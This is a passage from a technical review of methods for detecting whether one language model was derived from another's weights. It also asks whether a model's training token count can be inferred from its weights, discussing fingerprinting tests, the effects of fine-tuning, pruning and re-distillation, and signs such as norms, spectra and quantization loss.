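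Shao and colleagues suggest that comparing weights works best because independently trained models have very different weights, while shared inputs push their activations and gradients towards similar patterns. Tang and colleagues' control with untrained models supports this explanation. Output-based methods have improved since. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models' answers change when the same questions are altered. On LeaFBench, it outperformed the training-free, output-based methods it was tested against.

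The benchmark makes weight-based methods look somewhat better than they are. Some of its test cases change only a system prompt or a sampling setting, which leaves the weights unchanged, so these methods score the same file several times. The benchmark also doesn't test changes inside the attention heads, where the standard-deviation method is weak. Its "distilled" models must have inherited weights from their sources rather than being freshly initialized students, since both weight-based methods identified them perfectly.

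Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many wrongful accusations. Suppose an examiner tests 100 suspect models, each against one possible parent, and five of them are copies. At the rates in the table, HuRef would on average detect 4.7 of the five copies and wrongly flag 0.95 of the other 95 models, so about one accusation in six would be false. With REEF, almost one accusation in four would be false. If the examiner instead compared one innocent model with 1,000 public ones, a 1% rate would produce about ten false matches.

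### What a very small p-value establishes

An exact test solves the problem of many comparisons, because the examiner can require a p-value far below one in a million and still detect every undisguised descendant in Zhu and colleagues' collection. At 10^−300, coincidence is no longer a serious explanation, but the probability that the examiner is wrong for some other reason is much higher. Somebody may have mislabelled a file, the software may have a bug, or the two models may have shared a random seed. If the chance of a mislabelled file is one in a thousand, a smaller p-value doesn't reduce it. Repeating the whole procedure with independently downloaded files and known unrelated models is more useful. The same applies to MDIR's bounds, which are smaller still.

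The p-value also doesn't measure how much one model inherited from another. In a model with 32 blocks of 11,008 hidden units, a rank correlation of 0.07 in every block would bring the combined p-value below 10^−308. A single copied block could do the same, even if the developer had trained all the others from scratch. Zhu and colleagues found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. To find out how much two models share, the examiner has to test their parts separately.

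Like the robust test, the exact test can't distinguish direct descent from shared ancestry. The 21 Llama-architecture models form six family trees with only 15 direct links between a parent and its fine-tune. The other 54 related pairs are more distant relatives, such as two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2, so in most of the pairs that the test correctly linked, neither model was made directly from the other. An accuser who has ruled out coincidence still has to rule out a common ancestor that both developers may have been entitled to use.

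## How far further training moves the weights

A lineage test can succeed only if further training leaves enough of the original weights to recognize. Two numbers describe how far a model has moved. Relative displacement divides the size of the change by the size of the original:

s = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

Here W is the list of original weights, W′ is the list after the change, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Cosine similarity measures only the change in direction. If a developer halves every weight, s is 0.5 but the cosine similarity is still 1.

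For random noise, either number gives the other. Suppose W′ = W + N, where the noise N has size s‖W‖. Over millions of weights, the positive and negative products of noise and weight nearly cancel, so N is almost perpendicular to W. The dot product of W and W′ is then ‖W‖², and by Pythagoras' theorem the length of W′ is ‖W‖√(1 + s²). Therefore

cosine similarity = ‖W‖² / (‖W‖ · ‖W‖√(1 + s²)) = 1/√(1 + s²)

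### Noise that ruins a model but not the match

Zhang and Goldstein added four levels of noise to the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B and left all the other weights alone. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for Qwen.

| Noise s | Cosine similarity | MDIR trace as share of maximum | REEF score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 50.4% / 54.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.99998 / 0.99992 | 0.997 / 0.999 | 49.7% / 53.7% |
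| 0.3 | 0.958 | 0.9998 / 0.9993 | 0.973 / 0.985 | 40.0% / 51.3% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.998 / 0.992 | 0.582 / 0.721 | 27.1% / 26.0% |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.982 / 0.931 | 0.291 / 0.455 | 25.7% / 24.9% |

The cosine similarities agree with the formula to three decimals. Zhang and Goldstein label them as HuRef's, but this agreement suggests that they are plain cosines of the embeddings, so an examiner can't learn anything from them about HuRef's invariant terms.

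Noise destroys a model's usefulness long before it hides the model's lineage. At s = 1, MMLU accuracy is close to chance, but MDIR's match is still almost perfect. Qwen's perplexity on LAMBADA, a measure of how badly a model predicts the last word of a passage, rises from 9.6 to 31,412. Llama's rises only from 3.95 to 37.9, so it can still predict some words.

The noise averages out because MDIR's product E′ᵀE, which here equals EᵀE + NᵀE, sums over every token. A diagonal entry of EᵀE is a sum of V squares, one per vocabulary token, so it grows in proportion to V. An entry of NᵀE is a sum of V products with random signs, so its typical size grows only as √V. With Qwen's 151,936 rows and s = 1, the signal in a diagonal entry is about 390 times the typical noise.

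The small errors add up over the d coordinates of the stream. If the embeddings are evenly spread, the trace is roughly 1 − s²d/(4V) of its maximum. This gives 0.998 for Qwen at s = 1, which matches the measured value, and 0.946 for Llama at s = 3, slightly above the measured 0.931.

The experiment rules out noise as a practical disguise. But training can push many token rows in the same direction, and such changes don't average out as noise does, so the effect of long training has to be measured on real descendants.

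### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* measures how supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, changed INTELLECT-3, an acknowledged descendant of GLM-4.5-Air. The analysis covers only the normalization gains, about 190,000 numbers. In layers 0 to 2, more than 90% of the gains changed, compared with 10% to 50% in layers 3 to 12 and fewer than 10% from layer 13 onwards. The average change fell from about 5×10⁻⁴ in the first layer to 10⁻⁶ in layer 40. After centring, the correlation between INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air was still about 1.0, whereas the correlation between Upstage's Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air was 0.01. Sionic AI, whose chief executive had earlier accused Upstage of copying GLM-4.5-Air, revised its technical conclusion accordingly.

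Sionic AI infers that the fine-tuning concentrated on early layers, but rounding may explain part of the pattern. The bfloat16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with their size, from about 0.0002 near 0.05 to about 0.004 near 0.75. Gains in these models tend to be larger in later layers, so a change big enough to alter a small early gain could be lost to rounding in a later one.

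Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights a little, while reinforcement learning changes far fewer. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each kind of training, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. Supervised fine-tuning left 6–15% of weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning left 68.5–96.0% unchanged, and the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86.0% after more than 8,000 training steps.

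The changed weights lay in almost every matrix, though the normalization gains hardly moved. The changes were nearly full rank, so no small set of directions could describe them. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already produce, which requires little adjustment. They also found sparse changes after supervised fine-tuning on a model's own selected answers, so an examiner can't treat sparsity as proof of reinforcement learning.

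When further training changes few weights, an undisguised copy is easy to recognize because it still closely matches the original in most positions. By a rough estimate, two unrelated models stored in bfloat16 would match this closely in only about one position in a thousand.

The same training stage can affect a particular matrix differently in different models. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared the main directions of the final scoring matrix before and after instruction tuning. They barely changed in Gemma-2-2B, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B several directions that had favoured brackets and punctuation came to favour words in several languages. This contrast may overstate how much Qwen's weights moved, because the largest singular values of its matrix, apart from the first, are close together, and a small change to a matrix can thoroughly mix directions whose singular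 values are nearly equal.

### Hundreds of billions of further tokens

Continued pretraining can move a model much further. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, measured the plain cosine similarity between Llama 2 7B and several descendants. Meditron, trained on 48 billion more tokens, scored 1.0000, while Code Llama, trained on 500 billion more, scored 0.6863. If Code Llama's change were perpendicular to the original weights, its relative displacement would be about 1.06. Random noise of roughly that size in the embeddings alone had reduced two models to chance performance. Code Llama still works well because training determined the direction of its change.

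The number of tokens does not determine the displacement. A finance model scored 0.9979 after 5 million further tokens, lower than WizardMath's 1.0000 after 1.8 billion. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, could easily produce such a reversal. Activations show no simple order either. Using REEF's kernel alignment, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) reported in *FNF* that Llama 2's chat version scored 0.74 against Vicuna, which had 370 million further tokens, and 0.998 against a Chinese model, which had 13 billion further tokens.

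Llemma continues from Code Llama, and the exact test of Zhu and colleagues still linked it to Llama 2. Zeng and colleagues put Llemma's training after Llama 2 at 700 billion tokens rather than 750 billion. Even the lower figure is 35% of Llama 2's training, just above the European Commission's one-third threshold.

Zeng and colleagues report AWM's results for descendants as the number of standard deviations separating them from unrelated pairs. The scores below are conversions of those results to AWM's 100-point scale, based on the models that also have a published similarity score.

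| Descendant | Parent | Further tokens | Approximate AWM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | 520 billion | 71 |
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 700 billion | 71 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | Qwen2 7B | 700 billion | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 trillion | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5 trillion | 38 |

No unrelated pair scored above 1.5, so even the lowest of these scores is clear evidence that the two models are related. Alibaba reports training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so the coder model's extra 5.5 trillion are about 31% of the original run. Llemma's further training was a slightly larger share of its original run, but it scored far higher, so the share alone can't predict how much similarity remains.

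### Pruning, merging and mixture-of-experts models

Pruning a large share of a model's weights can change the weights as a whole relatively little, because the ones removed are the smallest. If the weights follow a normal distribution, setting the smallest half to zero leaves a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, and setting the smallest 85% to zero leaves 0.75. Thakur and Khoury separated every descendant from every independent model on a small-network benchmark that included pruning of up to 85%.

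Removing whole units or layers changes the shapes of the matrices, but a 1.3-billion-weight model cut from Llama 2 7B still scored about 84 on AWM. Meta's pruned models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, scored only about 30 and 4. Their later training probably accounts for much of the difference, since Meta reports training the Llama 3.2 models on up to 9 trillion tokens.

Merging usually averages the weights of related models, which can bring the result closer to their common parent. If two fine-tunes have each moved a distance s from the parent in perpendicular directions, their average is s/√2 from it. On LeaFBench's merged models, Tong and colleagues found that HuRef ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 98.1% of the time, and REEF did so 95.4%.

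When a developer upcycles a model into a mixture-of-experts, the attention matrices and embeddings that AWM compares can carry over directly. AWM gave Qwen1.5-MoE a score of about 49 against its smaller parent. A developer can also deepen a model by repeating layers. Zhang and Goldstein recovered the layout of SOLAR-10.7B, which consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by its last 24.

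Zeng and colleagues tested ten related pairs for each kind of change. The table shows how many of the ten each method found when the cut-off allowed a false-positive rate of at most 1%, which meant no false positives among the 90 unrelated pairs.

| Change | AWM | HuRef | Standard deviations | Plain cosine | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
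| Continued pretraining | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Pruning | 10 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Upcycling | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The standard-deviation method found 99.2% of related pairs on LeaFBench but only three of these ten after continued pretraining. An examiner who suspects heavy retraining should therefore not rely on error rates measured on ordinary fine-tunes.

### Why the starting coordinates survive

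A model with two weights shows why training preserves traces of its starting point. Suppose the output depends only on the product ab, and the loss is (ab − 1)². Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by it changes nothing, so the loss is flat in the direction (a, −b). The gradient is 2(ab − 1)(b, a), and its dot product with the flat direction is

2(ab − 1)(ab − ab) = 0

Training therefore never moves along the flat direction, and if the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) ends near (2.06, 0.49), and one that starts at (0.1, 2) ends near (0.49, 2.06). The two finished models behave identically, but their weights still show where each began.

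Nguyen and Montúfar's example showed that this reasoning does not rule out all drift for rotations of the residual stream. A more reliable argument is based on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. If the optimizer treats all directions alike, rotating the starting weights rotates every later step in the same way. Two runs on the same data whose starting weights differ only by a rotation would therefore produce models that differ by exactly that rotation. This holds for plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, and for the newer optimizer Muon.

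It holds only approximately for Adam, the usual choice for language models, which adjusts each weight's step to the typical size of that weight's gradients. In the two-weight example, an idealized Adam raises both weights by the same amount, from (2, 0.1) to about (2.33, 0.43). The value of a² − b² rises from 3.99 to 5.24, but a is still clearly larger than b. For full-sized models, the evidence is empirical. Zhang and Goldstein report strong matches after trillions of further tokens with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

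### Traces of the random seed

If training preserves a model's starting coordinates, the finished model might still carry traces of its first random weights. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained models and found that these weights already affect behaviour. A 1.2-billion-weight GPT-2 model predicted the same token after 6.35% of the sequences with one seed, and a different token after 10.20% with another. If predictions were spread evenly over the roughly 50,000 possible tokens, each would be predicted about 0.002% of the time.

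The bias begins in the feed-forward blocks. Activation functions such as GELU pass positive numbers and mostly suppress negative ones, so their outputs have a nonzero average. The next random matrix turns this average into a shift in the same direction for every token. Attention then averages over many positions, which cancels most differences between tokens but not the shared shift. In a simplified network, outputs for different sequences had a cosine similarity of 0.31 after one feed-forward block and 0.98 after averaging over 128 positions.

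The effect was much weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token exceeded 0.09%. Gated blocks probably explain this. They multiply by Ux, which is negative as often as positive in an untrained model, and this brings the average back towards zero.

Tong and colleagues' SeedPrints test looks for the remains of this bias in four steps:

1. Give both models the same random input vectors and record their final hidden states.
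2. List the coordinates with the lowest average in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
3. For each of these coordinates, compute the rank correlation between the two models across the inputs.
4. Check whether the correlations are higher than those between random numbers, and call the models related if the p-value is below 0.01.

Four small Llama-style models were trained from different seeds on about 10 billion tokens, using the same data in the same order. In the main version of the test, comparing each model with its own random initial weights gave p-values between 5.6×10⁻⁴ and 4.0×10⁻¹⁰. No comparison with another model's initial weights gave a p-value below 0.035. The underlying correlation is tiny, about 0.006 when measured on token probabilities.

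Plain cosine similarity also distinguished the seeds. Each trained model scored about 0.58 against its own starting weights. In a related test, Tong and colleagues trained a model further on code. The result scored 0.585 against its parent, while a model from another seed scored 0.301. The 0.301 is well above 0, probably because normalization gains start at 1 in every model, about fifty times the size of a typical starting weight.

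Tong and colleagues conclude from the code experiment that earlier methods' scores reflect the training data more than the lineage. This seems fair for REEF, which scored the unrelated model higher (0.580) than the true descendant (0.557). But HuRef ranked the two correctly, giving the true descendant 0.123 and the unrelated model 0.026, and failed only because Tong and colleagues required a score of 0.8.

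SeedPrints gave a p-value of 0.002 when comparing Code Llama with Llama 2, but an examiner who searched 1,000 unrelated models would expect about two results that low by chance. It also compares coordinates by position, so the examiner would first have to undo any reordering or rotation of the stream.

The seed experiments were also short. Most training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With an average learning rate of 1.5×10⁻⁴, a decay setting of 0.1 and 500,000 steps, this alone would shrink the original random values to about 0.06% of their size. In a full-scale model, a trace of the seed would have to survive mainly in the coordinates that training kept using. Some trace may also survive in behaviour. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) found that even a different random seed can make models trained on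 the same data distinguishable by their text.

### How much training would erase lineage

Nobody knows how much further training it would take to erase the evidence of a model's lineage. Further training equal to about a third of the original run was not enough for Llemma or Qwen2.5-Coder. Llama 3.2 1B kept recognizable blocks after heavy pruning and a training run longer than most models' entire pretraining. Zhang and Goldstein's small models with shared random starting weights still matched after complete training runs on different data. Doubling a model's training would therefore probably not be enough, although AWM's falling scores suggest that much more training might defeat particular tests.

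Training the 7-billion-weight model, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, on another 750 billion, as for Llemma, would take about 3.2×10^22 operations, and the lineage would probably still be obvious. Another 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4×10^22 operations, as many as a new run, and might still not hide the lineage. With the same compute, the developer could train from fresh random weights, which are independent of the old model from the first step. Light fine-tuning uses a two-thousandth of that compute, far too little to hide the lineage.

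## Whether signs of the amount of training survive

If a developer did start from its own random weights, the examiner has no reference model to match and may only want to know whether training ran longer than declared. The 7-billion-weight model declared at 2 trillion tokens, for example, might have seen 4 trillion or 20 trillion. To detect this, the examiner needs a property of the weights that keeps changing as training continues. The four main candidates are the size of the weights, the shape of their spectra, the damage done by storing them at low precision, and the damage done by fine-tuning. Researchers measured these for other purposes, so they published no false positive rates for detecting false declarations.

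### Weight norms

Each training step adds an update roughly perpendicular to the existing weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared size of a weight matrix, ‖W‖², rises by a similar amount each time. Its size, or norm, therefore grows as the square root of the number of steps. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found this pattern in 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a model with 220 million weights. If every model followed this pattern, an examiner could estimate the number of training steps from the weights.

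Weight decay breaks the pattern. In a simplified model from *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), ρ is the typical size of a weight, η the learning rate and λ the decay setting. Each step changes ρ² to

(1 − ηλ)²ρ² + η²

The weights stop growing when shrinkage from weight decay balances growth from updates. This happens at ρ ≈ √(η/2λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so the final size does not depend on the number of steps. ρ approaches this value exponentially, over roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 3×10⁻⁴, λ = 0.1 and 4 million tokens per step, that is about 16,700 steps, or 67 billion tokens.

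Real runs behave roughly this way. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), the norms of the query and key matrices stopped growing between 120 and 180 billion tokens. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how spectra change in training, puts the peak near 100 billion. In a run of 2 trillion tokens, the norm therefore stops tracking the token count within about the first tenth of training. After that, it depends mostly on the learning rate and the decay setting. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) found that even the constant in this relation varies between training regimes.

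*Learnable Multipliers* (2026) reports that the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks kept growing late in training. It attributes this to drift along a symmetry. The normalization before each block cancels the overall scale of the residual stream, so that scale can drift without changing the model's output. But a developer can reverse this kind of growth without any training.

Rescaling makes raw norms useless as a sign of the amount of training. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) prove in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that rescaling a two-layer ReLU network can push any of the usual norm-based measures above or below any chosen value.

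### The tails of the spectrum

Training pushes some singular values far beyond the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur curve that random weights follow, and the density of the largest squared singular values falls roughly as a power law, x^(−α). *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) described a progression from random-like spectra to heavy-tailed ones. In later work on the same theory, an α between 2 and 6 indicates a well-trained layer, and a higher α suggests too little training.

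The best recent evidence for this approach is in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026). Its measure uses only the final matrix and, at its best setting, compares the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values with their geometric mean. The measure tracked test accuracy across the Pythia models and across the Qwen3.5 models, as well as test error during training. But accuracy depends on model size and data as well as training length, so the measure is only an indirect indicator of the number of training tokens.

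Another problem is how early the power-law tail forms. *Diffract* found that it was already present after 20 billion tokens, 1% of the run declared in the example. From 100 billion tokens onwards, the spectra of attention heads developed outliers and several narrow peaks. These later features might indicate training length, but nobody has published a way to estimate a token count from them.

Other choices change the tail too. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) shows that the tail's heaviness varies with batch size among networks that all reached a training loss below 0.01. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that α after training depends partly on α at initialization. They also kept α between 18 and 20 throughout training in small digit-recognition networks, which performed about as well as networks held between 2 and 6.

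Reordering and rotation don't change a matrix's singular values. Multiplying the whole matrix by one number changes them but not α, which depends only on their ratios. In a gated block, however, a developer can scale each hidden unit by its own factor, and α changes if the factors differ.

Mason-Williams and colleagues replaced single layers of GPT-2 with random numbers. Performance often hardly changed, but α for most of those layers moved far outside the usual range. The researchers call such replacements functionally preserving, though they are not exact symmetries because the outputs change somewhat. Still, one layer's α can be a very misleading measure of how long the model trained.

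One method has succeeded, in a narrow case. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) uses the singular values of an image model's LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a frozen base model, to predict how many images the model was fine-tuned on. The method first fine-tunes many models on datasets of known size, then finds those whose singular values are closest to the examined model's. It requires both the fine-tuning changes, separated from all earlier training, and reference models whose dataset sizes are known, and an examiner with a single finished model has neither.

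### Loss of quality under quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few levels, 16 of them at 4 bits. Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, proposed the resulting rise in loss as a gauge of how fully a model has been trained. Their explanation is that late in training the weights settle into small adjustments, and rounding moves them further than those adjustments did. From more than 1,500 quantized Pythia checkpoints, they fitted

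added loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

where P is the number of bits. For a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits, this gives about 0.14 at 2 trillion tokens, 0.21 at 4 trillion and 0.48 at 20 trillion. Those token counts are far beyond the 206 billion that the checkpoints covered. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found a similar rise in 465 smaller training runs, mostly governed by the number of tokens per weight.

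On these formulas alone, an examiner could hope to detect a twofold understatement. But *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) found that both earlier studies had failed to separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of a run. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, the quantization error stayed nearly flat over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, then jumped when the rate fell. In the paper's own experiments with a 160-million-weight model, runs of about 10 to 100 billion tokens ended with comparable errors, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' formula predicts more than three times as much error for the longest run as for the shortest.

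The error can also fall. For SmolLM3, it fell during training on longer texts, rose during mid-training on reasoning data, and fell again during the next two stages. The published model is a weighted average of two checkpoints and has a lower error than either. An honest developer who averages checkpoints would therefore appear to have trained the model less than they did.

Rotation changes this sign of training because rounding error depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the weights are (7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and the levels are the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The three small weights round to 0, and the total squared error is 0.48. A rotation whose entries are all ½ or −½ turns the weights into (4.1, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3). With the levels rescaled to fit the new largest entry, the total squared error falls to 0.14. QuaRot uses rotations to reduce this error, so a developer can lower a model's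 quantization loss for ordinary reasons.

### Sensitivity to noise and fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer training can make a model easier to damage. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than one trained on 2.3 trillion, though the longer-trained version was better before tuning. They did not see this drop after fine-tuning in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. In controlled experiments, they trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The damage rose steadily with the number of training tokens.

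The mechanism is curvature. Near the end of training the gradient is small, so a change Δ in the weights raises the loss by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The same change does more damage where the loss curves more sharply.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, measured the effect of noise on checkpoints of five models. In SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, sensitivity to noise was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, the harm from fine-tuning jumped at the same point, though Rofin et al. stop short of claiming that the falling rate caused it. Quantization is also a small change to the weights, so an examiner who finds both high quantization loss and high sensitivity to noise should count them as roughly one piece of evidence.

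Rescaling also changes how sensitive a model is to noise in its weights. Suppose the output depends on the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Independent noise of size 0.1 on each weight changes the product by about 0.14. If a developer rewrites the weights as 10 and 0.1, the product is the same, but the same noise now changes it by about 1. Rotation doesn't change sensitivity to random noise that is equally strong in every direction, because the noise stays that way after a rotation. Rotation can affect a test that fine-tunes the model with Adam, however, because Adam's steps depend on the coordinates.

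### Putting the weights in a standard form

An examiner can undo known rewrites before measuring anything. The aim is a procedure that turns a model and every rewritten copy of it into the same file:

1. Absorb the gains into the matrices that follow them. Then multiply everything that writes to the stream by one constant, so that the embeddings have a fixed average size.
2. Rotate the stream so that its coordinates are the eigenvectors of EᵀE, where E is the embedding matrix, in order of eigenvalue. If a developer rotated the stream by R, the eigenvectors rotated with it, so the new coordinates come out the same apart from their signs, which a fixed rule can settle.
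3. Scale each hidden unit so that its row of U and its column of D have equal length. In attention, split each product W_O W_V evenly between its two matrices, and fix the turn and stretch of each query–key pair by a similar rule.
4. Put hidden units and heads in order by a fixed rule, such as length.

When eigenvalues are nearly equal, even a little further training makes step 2 unstable. For quantization, the examiner can instead average the loss over many random rotations. A developer's rotation followed by a uniformly random one is still uniformly random, so the developer's rotation does not change the expected average.

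The table shows what the procedure has to repair. It assumes that the examiner has absorbed the gains.

| Sign | Reordering units | Rescaling units | Rotating the stream | Ordinary choices that also change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of a matrix | same | changed | same | learning rate, weight decay |
| Spectral tail | same | changed if uneven | same | batch size, initialization |
| Loss under quantization | can change | changed | changed | falling learning rate, averaging |
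| Damage from noise | same | changed | same | falling learning rate, optimizer |

A standard form fixes the problems in the middle three columns, at least for known rewrites, but not the one in the last column. Standardizing weights can preserve useful information. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) tested programs that classify small image networks from their weights. One was 97.5% accurate on both original and standardized weights, and another was 95.8% accurate on the original weights and 95.6% on the standardized ones. For language models, Ouyang and colleagues calibrated their formula on weights in the coordinates that training left them in, and nobody has published an equivalent calibration for standardized weights.

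### What a billion tokens can shift

Light fine-tuning is harder to undo than a rewrite because the examiner doesn't know the earlier weights. But training on a billion extra tokens, 0.05% of the original compute, takes only 250 steps at 4 million tokens per step.

That is too little to change the norms much. With a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.1, weight decay would shrink the weights by 0.075%. Sixteen times as many steps, each on a smaller batch, would shrink them by about 1%. By Weyl's theorem, the largest singular values probably change little too, but nobody has published measurements of α before and after such a run.

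Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) made the nearest measurement for quantization loss and fine-tuning damage in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They started with a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more in two ways. One run used the standard recipe. The other changed only the optimizer, using one that favours flatter regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. Before any further change, the two models scored 43.2 and 42.9 on a set of benchmarks. The flatter model then lost 40% less under 4-bit quantization and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics, but did no better after fine-tuning on music data.

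If a 40% smaller drop in benchmark performance meant a 40% smaller rise in loss, Ouyang and colleagues' formula would give a training token count 2.6 times lower. A choice affecting the last 1.25% of the tokens could therefore hide that a declared count is half the true one, or make an honest count look too high. But that share is 25 times larger than the share used in light fine-tuning, and nobody has measured whether a billion tokens would have a similar effect on a model trained on trillions.

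After re-distillation, the student's norms, spectra and sensitivity come from its own training run, so they are not evidence of how long its teacher trained.

On present evidence, none of the four signs could support an accusation that a developer had reported only half its true token count. An examiner might detect a tenfold understatement if they also had other models from the same developer, made with the same recipe and with known token counts. An examiner with only the finished file would be much less likely to detect it.

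### Capability as a floor on compute

No function-preserving transformation can change what a model is able to do, so the examiner can also ask whether the declared training was enough to produce the model's abilities. Shavit notes that total training compute has been an indicator of capability. Scaling laws make the relation precise for the loss. For the Pythia models, Ouyang and colleagues fitted

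loss = [(4.74×10^19 / N)^0.113 + 7.63×10^10 / D]^0.399

For 7 billion weights, this gives the following losses:

| Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 20 billion | 3.07 |
| 200 billion | 2.80 |
| 2 trillion | 2.773 |
| 4 trillion | 2.771 |

Suppose a developer declares 20 billion training tokens and the model's loss on the same kind of text is 2.80. Reaching that loss with Pythia's methods would have taken ten times as many tokens, so the declaration needs explaining. But between 2 and 4 trillion tokens, the predicted difference in loss is only 0.002, which is too small to use. Those last two rows also extrapolate well beyond the data behind the formula. The floor is therefore most useful for detecting large understatements of short training runs.

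The floor holds only for a given set of methods. If better data or a better optimizer lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the tokens, the floor falls to a third of its previous value, and the examiner may not know about the improvement. Kumar and colleagues warn that fitted constants can vary drastically with small differences in implementation. Benchmarks are an even weaker basis for a floor because scaling laws did not reliably predict performance on particular tasks, as Shavit pointed out in 2023.

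An examiner also can't easily use published models to set a new floor for the amount of training. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists models with 8 billion weights trained on 1 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. The published totals also don't all count the same stages. *Limite 1B* (2026) includes distillation in its own total but leaves out reinforcement learning. For MiniCPM5 2B, it counts only a late stage of 1 trillion tokens.

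Distillation also weakens the floor, because a student may need fewer tokens to reach the same ability. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while a teacher supplies a probability for every possible token. Starting from someone else's weights reduces the training needed even more, because the model has most of the ability from the start. In both cases the floor still applies to the total computation, including the teacher's or the base model's, but the developer's own run can fall far below it. A small declared run may therefore hint at an undeclared parent, but it could also reflect an undeclared teacher, an understated token count, or better methods.

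## What re-distillation erases and what it costs

A freshly initialized student contains none of its teacher's weights, so the examiner has no inherited weights to match. This makes re-distillation a thorough disguise, but it is expensive. How much it erases depends partly on whether the student learns to imitate the teacher's probabilities, text or internal states.

### Three ways to imitate a teacher

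In ordinary training, the loss at one position is −ln q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model gave to the token x that actually came next. Distillation on output probabilities uses the teacher's whole prediction as the target instead. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss as

loss = −τ² Σ p(a) ln q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for a and q is the student's. Both models' scores are first divided by the temperature τ, so a high τ makes the probabilities more even. Busbridge and colleagues trained the best students with τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

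Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the", the next token is "mat", and only three tokens are possible. The last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes the student's score for a token up or down.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from ordinary loss | Push from distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| sofa | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| roof | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.15 |

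Ordinary training pushes "sofa" and "roof" down equally, but distillation raises "sofa" and lowers "roof", so the student also learns which wrong answers were nearly right. The distillation loss here is 0.970, and it would fall to 0.898 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The difference of 0.072 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

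Storing the teacher's full predictions is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, predictions for 1.5 trillion positions would fill 384 petabytes. A developer can instead run the teacher alongside the student, or store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Busbridge and colleagues found that training on only these probabilities made students worse unless the loss also included the ordinary next-token term.

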